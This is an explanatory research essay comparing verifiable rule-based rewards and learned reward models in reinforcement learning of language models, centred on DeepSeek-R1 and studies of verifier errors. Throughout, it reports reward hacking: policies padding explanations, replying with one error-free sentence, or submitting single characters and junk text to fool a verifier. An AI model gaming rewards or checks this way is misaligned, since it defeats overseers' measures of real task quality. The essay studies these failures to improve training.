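# Verifiable rewards and learned reward models as guards against drift in reinforcement learning of language models

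## What drift means and how the two kinds of reward work

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each attempt a number, called the reward, and making attempts with high rewards more likely in future. A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one) across a very large body of text. Late in training, developers use reinforcement learning to move the model towards answers that people prefer or that are correct. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

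Rewards have to be computed automatically because a training run needs so many of them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained with 10,400 updates of 512 responses each, or more than five million responses to score. A learned reward model is a second neural network, trained on judgments of responses, whose predicted score is used as the reward. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed program that compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code. A reward for passing such a check of correctness is called a verifiable reward, and whatever does the checking is the verifier. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company chose rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks because learned reward models proved vulnerable to gaming in long runs.

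The policy can drift under either kind of reward, meaning it can change during training in ways its designer did not intend.

### One training step

Each training step of DeepSeek-R1-Zero starts with 32 questions. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, which differ because it picks tokens with some randomness. Each response consists of a chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and the answer itself. Each response receives a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-reward responses more probable and lower-reward ones less probable.

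"Better" here means better than the other responses to the same question. DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives a response with reward r the advantage

A = (r − mean) / std

where mean and std are the average and the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Take a group of four with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, −1, −1 and +1. The update raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth responses and lowers it in the other two, with a clipping rule to limit how far a single update can go. If only the first response had earned a 1, the mean would be 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The lone success would then have an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a rare success gets a harder push than a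 common one. If all four rewards agree, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing.

The formula uses only the rewards. If the fourth response was wrong and the verifier passed it by mistake, its advantage is still +1, and the policy moves towards it exactly as it moves towards the first. Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude more generally in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

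### Where the reward comes from

To make a learned reward model, a developer collects pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a judgment of which is better. The network is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the standard recipe, which rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. If the network scores the chosen response r_c and the rejected one r_r, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the chosen one is

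P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_c − r_r))

and training minimizes −log P over the pairs. Two equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen response gives 0.88 and a loss of 0.13, while a lead of 2 for the wrong one costs 2.13. Only the difference enters, so a score of 3 means nothing in itself. It is a prediction about which of two texts a judge would pick, and reinforcement learning then uses it as if it were a measure of quality.

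DeepSeek did build such a model, for the helpfulness of answers to general questions. It used 66,000 pairs, and the judge was another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which compared each pair four times with the order shuffled. DeepSeek averaged the four verdicts and kept only the pairs with a clear winner. It also made sure that chosen and rejected responses had comparable lengths across the whole dataset. That precaution points at the weakness of the method: if the preferred responses happen to be longer, the network can learn to pay for length, and nobody has to have wanted that. (Some learned reward models, the generative ones, write out an assessment before they give a score.)

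With a rule-based reward, a program scores each response. For a mathematics problem, the policy has to put its final answer in a box, and the program compares it with the reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, the program runs the submitted code against hidden test cases. For a bug fix, it runs unit tests, which are small checks of whether a function returns what it should. DeepSeek added a format reward of equal weight for putting the reasoning between the prescribed tags. Once all the responses in a group follow the format, this bonus raises every reward and the mean by the same amount, so it does not affect the advantage. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics data because it is hard to determine whether a proof is correct.

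*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, describes a trade-off between the two kinds of reward. A learned reward model works across many tasks, but it needs costly preference data and is prone to overfitting, bias and reward hacking. Rules need no second network and usually make training more stable, but they are typically specific to a task. The mathematics checker is an extreme case, since it tests only the boxed answer and the thousands of tokens before it do not affect the result.

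### The KL penalty

Nothing in the advantage holds the policy near the model from which it started. Developers usually add a separate term for that, the KL penalty, after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It needs a reference model, a frozen copy that is most often the policy as it stood at the start. For the responses that the policy writes, the training code computes how probable the same text would be under the reference model, and averages the difference of the logarithms:

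KL = average of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π_ref the reference model. The value is zero when the two models agree and grows when the policy gives more probability to text that the reference model would rarely produce. The training objective subtracts β times this value, where β is a coefficient the developer sets.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on the size of β, which was 0.001 in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run. At that value, a response that had become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model would lose one or two thousandths of a point, while a right answer earned a reward of 1. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, reasoning that a policy can end up far from its origin over thousands of steps and needs room to explore. The penalty therefore kept each stretch of the run fairly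 smooth but did not limit how far the policy could move from the original model in total.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the real goal on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking as what happens when optimization breaks that correlation. Under this definition, staying close to the base policy helps because the proxy can still be trusted there, but the base policy may not be very good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the resulting tradeoff. A strong penalty for moving away from the reference model ties the policy to that model's limits, while a weak one leaves the policy free to exploit errors in the reward.

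### Two distances

Drift is the gap between what the policy does and what the designer wanted, whereas KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The two are easy to confuse because they are correlated in some well-known experiments.

To see the second distance at all, one needs two rewards. The training reward is the one that drives the updates. The true reward is what the designer wants, as measured by some more trusted check on which the policy does not train. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got both by simulation. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human judge, so that its score counted as the true reward, and its verdicts served to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The policies then trained against the small ones. As KL from the starting policy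 grew, the true reward rose and later fell, while the training reward went on rising. The curve that fitted was

R = d (a − b log d)

with d the square root of KL, and a and b constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). Beyond that point, more optimization makes the policy worse. Where the peak lies must also depend on how many comparisons went into the reward model, a dependence taken up in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026).

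In this setup a KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve without raising the curve, though Gao and colleagues suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings. They also warned against using KL to compare optimization methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without altering either score, and a very small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially.

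DeepSeek-R1-Zero moved far from its starting model and improved. During training, the share of problems it solved on the first attempt at AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew much longer, and some mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. The training was meant to raise accuracy, but drift also occurred under the same reward, in the form of language mixing.

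*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite case, a short run that went wrong, on a task where the true reward can be computed exactly. The policy explains why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request, and must cite the features of the request that determined the decision. One verifier in the study, a fixed program, checks only whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, so citing extra ones never lowers the score. After 150 steps the policy was padding its explanations, in one instance citing eight features when three determined the decision. The training reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Word counts stayed normal, so monitoring length would not have revealed the problem. When the same starting policy was trained on the exact reward for 150 steps, its true reward rose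 to an average of 0.871 over two runs.

These experiments were small, with a 4-billion-parameter policy. The size of the damage did not replicate across setups, but its direction did in all ten repetitions, which is enough here. After the same number of steps, one policy performed better than it had at the start and the other performed worse.

### Forms of drift, and errors of the verifier

The padded explanations are an example of reward hacking, in which the training reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. In reward hacking, the policy gets better at what the training reward measures, even on new examples, but that differs from what the true reward measures.

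Drift can occur without reward hacking. Responses can grow longer because longer reasoning finds more right answers, or because something in the algorithm favours length. Language and style can change when no part of the reward depends on them, as with the mixed Chinese and English, or when a learned reward model scores a particular style higher. Lambert lists stock openers such as "Certainly!", hedging and flattery among the common signs of this in early chat models. Confidence can also change when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, because a lucky guess then receives as much as a well-founded answer and an honest "I don't know" receives nothing.

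For wrong answers that score well, two rates describe the verifier. The false positive rate is the probability that it accepts a response, given that the response is wrong. The false negative rate is the probability that it rejects a response, given that the response is right, as when a program that matches strings fails "0.5" because the answer key has "1/2". Write ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ for the two. If errors depend on nothing except whether the response is right, a wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one 1 − ρ⁻, so the gap between them is

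J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7. The policy still learns in the correct direction, but from a weaker signal.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors from errors tied to some property of the response, such as a format or a keyword, because a policy can learn to produce a keyword but not a random error. They call a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. They cite an experiment on arithmetic tasks in which the experimenters planted a false positive triggered by the word "python". The share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A similar flaw that took effect only half the time did not cause such a drop.

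Both rates also depend on what the designer counts as correct. Accepting a correct answer that came from faulty reasoning is a false positive only if the reasoning matters. Arunkumar and colleagues included a verifier that checked only the decision word, allow or block. It did no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones. Nearly every response had the right word, so the rewards within a group were usually the same, and 137 of the 150 steps carried no signal.

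### Whether the learned model is the cause

According to Lambert, over-optimization is unavoidable when the reward is a learned model, because the model is a soft approximation of what people want. If this is the only cause, using a program that checks answers instead should prevent over-optimization.

Two papers give reason to doubt that verifiable rewards are enough to prevent drift. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this property holds almost only when one of the two rewards is constant. The proof applies whether a neural network or a program computes the reward. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out conditions under which reward rises and correctness falls with a fixed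 verifier and no preference model. They also show that the information a developer can observe during such training is generally not enough to detect the wrong responses that the verifier accepts.

Neither result shows how often this happens with the checkers developers use, or how much harm it does. Answering those questions takes evidence, as does finding out whether removing the learned reward model stops the drift or whether the drift comes from somewhere else.

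## DeepSeek-R1's case against learned reward models, and the evidence for it

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in reasoning tasks for two reasons. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that these models were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, whether they scored whole responses or individual steps. Retraining them would also take a lot of computing power and complicate the training pipeline. DeepSeek therefore trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero using only rewards for accuracy and format.

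The two reasons are connected. A learned reward model is accurate, at best, on responses like those in its training data. As the policy changes over thousands of updates, it may write responses unlike any of them. To keep the scores accurate, the developer then has to sample from the new policy, collect fresh judgments and retrain the reward model, perhaps several times in one run. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a process reward model (a learned model that scores the separate steps of a solution) stayed fixed during training and lost accuracy as the run went on. An answer key stays accurate however much the policy changes.

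DeepSeek's savings are hard to estimate because its cost table lists GPU hours for R1-Zero (101,000), the supervised data (5,000) and R1 (41,000), but not for a reward model. Rules can also be slow to apply. DeepSeek's checking programs needed no GPU memory, but they ran slowly enough that its engineers had to overlap them with other work. Evaluation took so long for software engineering that the company made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning there, which it gives as the reason R1 improved so little on DeepSeek-V3 in that field.

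Using rules also limited which questions could go into the training data. DeepSeek used 26,000 mathematics problems with a definite answer, 17,000 competition programming problems, 8,000 bug fixes, 15,000 logic problems and 22,000 science questions. The science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options. A program can mark these without error, but a blind guess is right between 12.5% and 25% of the time. So the rules were reliable partly because DeepSeek left out questions they could not mark, and partly because only the final answer had to be right.

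### The learned models that DeepSeek kept

The company had used both rules and a learned reward model for DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model it released a month earlier, in December 2024. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes using DeepSeek-V3 itself as a generative reward model. The company kept some of this approach for DeepSeek-R1, which it built after R1-Zero to be readable and useful outside mathematics and code.

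DeepSeek built R1 in four stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, ran reinforcement learning, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 examples, and ran reinforcement learning a second time. In this last stage, mathematics, code and logic still had rule-based rewards, while one of two learned reward models scored responses to general requests.

The first of these scored helpfulness, and DeepSeek trained it on the 66,000 length-matched pairs described above. It scored only the final summary shown to the user, to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it. The other scored safety. DeepSeek trained it on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled "safe" or "unsafe", and applied it to the whole response, including the chain of thought, because harmful content could appear anywhere in it. The helpfulness model had the same architecture as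 R1, with an added layer for the score. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion active for any one token, which gives some weight to the complaint about the resources needed for retraining.

The second reinforcement learning stage lasted 1,700 steps. DeepSeek used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 because it had found that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking.

Within that limit, the learned rewards seem to have done no visible harm. DeepSeek reports these scores for the model just before the last stage and for the finished R1:

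| Benchmark | Before the last stage | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics, % solved) | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces (programming, rating) | 1746 | 2029 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, win rate) | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard (general requests, score) | 75.6 | 92.3 |

The large gains came on general requests, but the learned rewards may not explain them, because the stage also included new data and 1,700 steps of rule-based training. The benchmarks are also not quite independent of the reward. GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses in both AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format when it asked DeepSeek-V3 to judge the pairs for its helpfulness model. A policy could therefore do better on ArenaHard partly by learning what that style of judging favours. Human votes provide some reassurance. On 24 January 2025, R1 shared first place on Chatbot Arena,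 where users compare anonymous models, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

DeepSeek also used a language model to judge reasoning tasks when it prepared data for the second round of fine-tuning. To include questions that its rules could not mark, it gave DeepSeek-V3 the reference answer and the response, asked whether the response was correct, and kept only responses that passed. Using these verdicts as a filter is less risky than using them as a reward. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly accepts 3% of the responses in a fixed batch, only about that share of bad examples gets through. In reinforcement learning, the policy would learn to produce more of the wrongly accepted responses, and their share would grow.

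### What the hacking figure shows

DeepSeek supports its claim about hacking with an appendix figure from a training run that used the helpfulness reward model. During the run, the reward trends upwards while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. DeepSeek attributes this to systematic biases in the reward model, which led the policy to learn to write responses that scored well without matching what people prefer.

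The figure does not establish this, though it may well be right. DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model entirely on non-reasoning questions and did not design it to judge programs. A fall on Codeforces therefore shows that optimizing for helpfulness damaged a skill that the reward did not measure. The same could happen with a perfect measure of helpfulness, if the policy lost some programming ability as it became better at conversation. Distinguishing reward hacking from such a trade-off would require a third curve showing human ratings of the same general responses. If those ratings fell while the reward rose, the reward model would be at fault.

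The figure also shows only a single run, with no comparison run that used rule-based rewards. A direct test of DeepSeek's decision would train two copies of one policy on the same mathematics problems, one with the answer checker and the other with a reward model built for mathematics, and compare both on fresh problems. The figure helps explain why DeepSeek stopped at 400 steps more than it supports preferring rules on reasoning tasks.

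DeepSeek acknowledges that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and that a model-based reward becomes easier to exploit as training continues. For such tasks, it used supervised data with human annotation and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning. It calls scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks an open challenge and hopes that someone will find a robust reward model, so it is not arguing that learned reward models are unnecessary.

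### Weaker limits on the policy's movement

DeepSeek made the reward stricter but loosened the usual limits on how far the policy could move. In the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, as in R1-Zero, it used a KL coefficient of 0.001 and replaced the reference model every 400 steps. It also loosened the clipping rule in GRPO. The rule depends on the ratio between a token's probability under the current policy and its probability under the policy that wrote the response. In a response with a positive advantage, a token stops contributing to the update once this ratio exceeds 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, the limit would be 1.2, but DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first stage of R1, which raised the limit to 11. For responses with a negative advantage, the rule no longer had any effect, because the lower limit of 1 − ε fell to −9 and a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative. DeepSeek found that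 lower values of ε cut off the gradient for many tokens and made the model worse, though higher values could make training unstable.

With an answer checker, this is a reasonable exchange, because an answer key works as well for an unusual derivation as for a familiar one. But if the checker has a flaw that the policy can exploit, very little remains to stop the policy from exploiting it.

The last stage of R1's training fits this reasoning less well. DeepSeek names a lower sampling temperature (less randomness in the choice of tokens) as the key difference from the first stage and says it kept most of the other settings, so the KL coefficient presumably stayed at 0.001 while the learned rewards were in use. If so, the step limit was the main safeguard against exploitation of those rewards, and some of the hacking in DeepSeek's figure may be due as much to the loose settings as to the reward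 model. A run with a stronger penalty would help to separate the two causes, although in the 2022 experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early.

### The overoptimization curve

Those experiments remain the standard evidence that a learned reward fails under enough optimization. They date from before reasoning models. The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to the true reward was

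R = d (a − b log d)

with its peak at d = e^(a/b − 1). R is the gain over the starting policy, so it begins at zero, and at the peak it comes to b × d.

The gain falls back to zero when a − b log d = 0, or d = e^(a/b), which is e times the distance at the peak. Because KL is d squared, the KL at that point is e², or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever a and b are.

Take a = 1 and b = 0.4, numbers picked only to keep the arithmetic easy. The peak is at d = e^1.5, about 4.48:

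| KL from the start | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| 20 (peak) | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 8.00 | 1.35 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |
| 225 | 15.00 | −1.25 |

More than half of the possible gain comes by a KL of 1, and the policy has to move much further, to a KL of 20, to get the rest. The peak is sensitive to the constants. If a slightly better reward model lowers b from 0.4 to 0.35, the peak moves from a KL of 20 to 41 and its height rises from 1.79 to 2.24.

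On this account, a learned reward is useful up to a point, and a short run such as DeepSeek's 400 steps is a sensible way to use one. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because fitting a and b requires a measure of the true reward. In mathematics an answer key provides that measure, but a developer with an answer key can train on it directly and has less need of the learned model. The learned model is most needed for writing, where finding the point at which the true reward peaks takes repeated human judgments during the run.

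The exact curve may not hold for present-day training. Gao and colleagues only simulated the true reward, and DeepSeek's helpfulness model was more than two hundred times the size of the largest reward model Gao and colleagues trained against. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) summarize the 2022 result as showing that larger reward models delay the decline but do not prevent it. Gao and colleagues found this trend only within the range of sizes they tried, and with larger models the decline could in principle come so late that nobody trains long enough to reach it.

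Newer reward models still have weaknesses that a policy could find. *HARVE* (2026) tests eight open models with up to 20 billion parameters on pairs of answers, one good and one written to exploit the scoring. Depending on the model, the good answer scored higher in an average of 67.53% to 84.07% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. On one type of attack, hedge stripping, the worst model chose the good answer only 21.43% of the time. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones on most types of attack, so size alone did not protect against them. However, these scores are for fixed texts, and a weakness matters for training only if the policy writes that kind of text.

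### Process reward models used as rewards

Evidence from training itself, on reasoning tasks, comes mostly from process reward models. Their appeal lies in the questions from which GRPO learns nothing because every response is wrong. If the policy solves a problem with probability p and writes G responses, the chance that all of them get the same reward is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, there is about an 85% chance that all 16 of DeepSeek's responses to it will fail. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, measured how common this problem was for two small policies. On DAPO-MATH, a set of hard mathematics problems, a policy with 7 billion parameters earned no reward on 79.2% of the prompts, and the figure was still 77.5% after one pass of GRPO through the training data. A process reward model can score the steps of these failed attempts, so it provides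 a signal where the answer checker provides none.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what happens when that signal is the only reward. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, on problems from AIME 2024, with a different process reward model in each of two separate runs. One, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the Skywork family, estimates after each step how likely the solution is to succeed, and they used its estimate at the last step as the reward. The other, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is designed to find the first mistake, and they used the lowest score it gave any step as the reward.

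Both runs failed. With the Skywork model, the reward climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero and never exceeded 3 or 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within the first 100 steps and accuracy dropped to 0%. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so the lowest step score was perfect.

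Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork model had been rewarding by having the trained policy's solutions to new problems rephrased without changing the mathematics. The average reward on these problems rose from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, then fell to 0.472 when the solutions were rephrased. Wording alone therefore accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. By comparison, rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores given by a larger Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The other 57% of the gain survived rephrasing but is hard to attribute to better reasoning, because accuracy barely changed and Tiwari and colleagues describe the solutions as elaborate but flawed.

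Their tests before training would not have given much warning. They had also searched for strings of tokens that raise the score of a wrong solution. With 100 tokens, the average score rose from 0.237 to 0.954 on the small Skywork model but fell from 0.658 to 0.437 on the Qwen model. Yet the Qwen model was the one that the policy learned to exploit within 100 steps. The search covered only additions to an existing wrong solution, whereas the policy could leave out the solution entirely.

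The accuracy figures support only limited conclusions because AIME problems are far too hard for a policy of this size. Correct solutions were rare from the beginning, so training had little good work to reinforce. An answer checker would probably not have taught this policy much either, since it would have returned zero for nearly every solution and left the policy roughly where it was. The learned reward did change the policy, but for the worse.

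Agrawal and colleagues used problems better suited to their policies, from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and the harder MATH set. They tested combining the step scores into one reward for the whole response, either by taking the lowest score or by multiplying them all. The reward rose, but the share of answers the checker marked correct stayed flat. Gupta and Joshi list the outcome for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy as a collapse, with its GSM8K score falling from 71.11 to 31.16. This is stronger evidence than the AIME runs because the policy could solve the problems at first and lost much of that ability.

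Some of the damage may come from how the step scores were combined. If the scores are multiplied, a ten-step solution that scores 0.9 on every step gets 0.9^10, or about 0.35, while a one-step response that scores 0.9 gets 0.9. Taking the lowest score has a milder form of the same bias, because an extra step can lower the minimum but never raise it. With either method, a policy can improve its reward by writing less, which fits the one-sentence responses in the Qwen run. Agrawal and colleagues also found that the combined scores matched correctness fairly well on easier problems but much less well on hard ones, where one would most want a learned reward. Many correct solutions to the hard problems received low scores.

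### Counter-evidence on process rewards

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, blame the training method. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of all later rewards, with more distant ones counting somewhat less, so a policy can collect more reward by adding steps that score well, even if the solution fails. For example, three steps scoring 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 add up to 2.0, and adding two more 0.9 steps before the bad one raises the total to 3.8. Cheng and colleagues instead credit each step with the lowest of the later rewards, so both versions get 0.2.

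With this change, training on a process reward model achieved results comparable to training on verifiable rewards, about three times as efficiently. With the usual sum, training collapsed at the start. *Stop Summation* also describes three ways policies gamed the step scores: thinking without solving the problem, writing a single step, and writing no steps. Adding a small number of rewards based on the correct answer reduced this gaming further. The resulting policy, trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

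This result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that learned rewards fail on reasoning tasks. But taking the minimum is not enough to prevent collapse, since the run with the Qwen reward model also used the lowest score and collapsed. Cheng and colleagues assigned credit to individual steps and trained a larger policy that was already specialized in mathematics, while Tiwari and colleagues gave one score to the whole response. Nobody seems to have varied these differences one at a time. Verifiable rewards had problems too, as long, repetitive responses that the answer checker had marked correct also caused training to collapse.

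Agrawal and colleagues kept the process reward model but limited when it is used. The answer checker alone determines the reward whenever a group contains both right and wrong responses. The step scores are used only if every response in the group is wrong, and each step is then credited with the sum of its own score and those after it, compared with the average for that prompt. They report less reward hacking than with combined step scores, and average accuracy gains of about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 12% for the 7-billion-parameter one. Cheng and colleagues hold summing responsible for hacking, so these results suggest that the form of the credit matters less when a checker determines the reward on every question the policy can sometimes solve.

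DeepSeek's decision looks sound for the run it had in mind, which involved thousands of steps, loose limits on movement, and a large supply of questions with known answers. The published evidence is much narrower than the reason DeepSeek gave. The training studies use policies of 7 billion parameters or fewer and concern process reward models, while DeepSeek's own figure concerns a model of helpfulness. Gupta and Joshi also call the choice of rules sound, because accepting wrong answers does more harm than rejecting right ones when the two error rates have the same sum. But they add that moving from rules to a model that judges answers is dangerous only if the policy can learn to trigger the judge's mistakes, which depends on the particular judge and policy.

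## Choosing what checks the answer: rule, trained model or both

When a task has a reference answer, a developer can use a program to compare the response with the reference, or a language model to judge whether the two agree. The developer can also combine them by running the model only on responses the program rejects. The model's task is easier here than that of the reward models described so far, because it only has to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, not whether a response is good.

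### What rules miss

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers for mathematics. They drew 1,000 questions from each of four training sets, sampled two responses to each question, and had GPT-4o label whether each response matched the reference answer. Two people also labelled 1,000 examples, and GPT-4o's labels closely matched theirs (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement).

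At least 99% of the responses that the checkers accepted from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were correct (a precision of at least 0.99). Their recall, the share of correct responses they accepted, averaged between 0.86 and 0.93 depending on the checker. The checker that mostly compares strings had the lowest recall, at 0.78 on the hardest set. The rejected correct answers included 45° where the answer key had π/4.

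The checkers did much worse on general science. Precision stayed at 0.98 or higher, but recall was between 0.35 and 0.58, so even the best checker rejected about four in ten correct responses. Recall also fell as the model writing the responses got stronger. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard questions that only strong models solve, whose answers are more difficult to match. If so, a checker will reject a larger share of correct responses as training improves the model.

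A checker's false positive rate depends partly on the share of responses that are correct, so high precision alone does not determine it. A checker with precision 0.99 and recall 0.93 accepts about 3.8% of wrong responses when 80% of all responses are correct, but only about 0.2% when 20% are correct.

Many false negatives come from the way developers set up the checker. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Fixing such a parser takes little work and adds no second model for the policy to exploit, so it makes sense to do that first.

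### Adding a model behind the rule

Huang and colleagues then trained policies with a hybrid verifier. The rule checks each response first, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecks those the rule rejects. The policy was the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. At each checkpoint, GPT-4o graded responses to 1,000 training questions, which gave a trusted score to compare with the training reward.

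The policy averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks with an ordinary small reasoning model as the second stage, and 55.0% with the rule alone. The gain of 2.3 points required 25.7% more training time. Training longer with the rule alone did not eliminate the difference.

They next tried to improve the second stage by fine-tuning the same small model on about 20,000 examples of correct verdicts. On responses that the rule had rejected, its average recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73, but it worked less well as a reward. Around step 450, the training reward jumped and diverged from GPT-4o's score, which later fell steeply. The policy had learned to submit a single character or a long run of meaningless text as its answer.

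Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison on a second mathematics set, Skywork-OR1, and on general science, and included another group's fine-tuned model, general-verifier:

| Verifier | DeepscaleR (six benchmarks) | Skywork-OR1 (six benchmarks) | Science (GPQA-Diamond) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy before training | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rule alone | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rule, then untuned model | 57.3 | not reported | not reported |
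| Rule, then general-verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |
| Rule, then their fine-tuned model | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the 55.6 does not reflect the collapse that followed. The hybrid helped most in science, where the rule missed the most correct answers. But the hacked verifier was also part of a hybrid. Running the rule first protects correct responses from the model's mistakes, but every wrong response that the rule rejects still goes to the model. Fine-tuning cannot fully explain the hacking, since general-verifier was also fine-tuned and gave good results.

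Whether a verifier writes out its reasoning before its verdict may matter more. The hacked verifier was generative and did so, while a discriminative verifier gives its verdict directly. When Huang and colleagues tested verifiers on 13 kinds of junk or manipulative answer, some generative ones accepted a given kind up to 77.9% of the time. A discriminative verifier with 3 billion parameters accepted at most 1.1% on the six kinds reported in most detail. When they trained a policy with it as the second stage, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the trusted score throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that generative verifiers are easier to fool because an attacker can steer the text they write before the verdict. That is plausible, but the hacked verifier and the discriminative one also differed in size and training data, and there was only one run of each.

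The untuned model behind the 57.3% was itself easy to fool, accepting between 5.3% and 25.5% of the same six kinds of junk. Nothing went wrong in training, but Huang and colleagues suspect that the policy was too weak to exploit this weakness. Training a stronger policy may not go as well.

A fixed test is still useful, if only because it shows which way a verifier errs. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains about 4,000 expert-level questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, each with one human-labelled response. Verifiers trained for the purpose were the most accurate, reaching 96.48% in chemistry, but they rejected some correct answers written in unusual forms. General-purpose models accepted more of these answers but were also more likely to accept wrong ones.

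More accurate answer classification improves training surprisingly little. Gupta and Joshi cite a trained verifier that was far more accurate than a standard rule but improved the resulting policy by only 0.8 points. They also describe TinyV, a hybrid that requires less compute. It gained 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step, but its developers did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

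### Why J scales the learning signal

Rules mostly reject correct answers and models more often accept wrong ones, so comparing them takes a measure that covers both errors. One is J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻ from the first section, where ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false positive and false negative rates. If errors depend only on whether the response is right, a wrong response earns ρ⁺ on average and a right one ρ⁺ + J. For a prompt that the policy answers correctly with probability s, the mean reward is therefore

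m = s(ρ⁺ + J) + (1 − s)ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + sJ

GRPO subtracts this mean from each reward:

right response: (ρ⁺ + J) − (ρ⁺ + sJ) = (1 − s)J

wrong response: ρ⁺ − (ρ⁺ + sJ) = −sJ

With a perfect verifier, the two values would be 1 − s and −s. Verifier errors multiply both by J, and the average reward for a wrong response cancels out. If J is zero, the policy has nothing to learn from, and if J is negative, it learns in the wrong direction.

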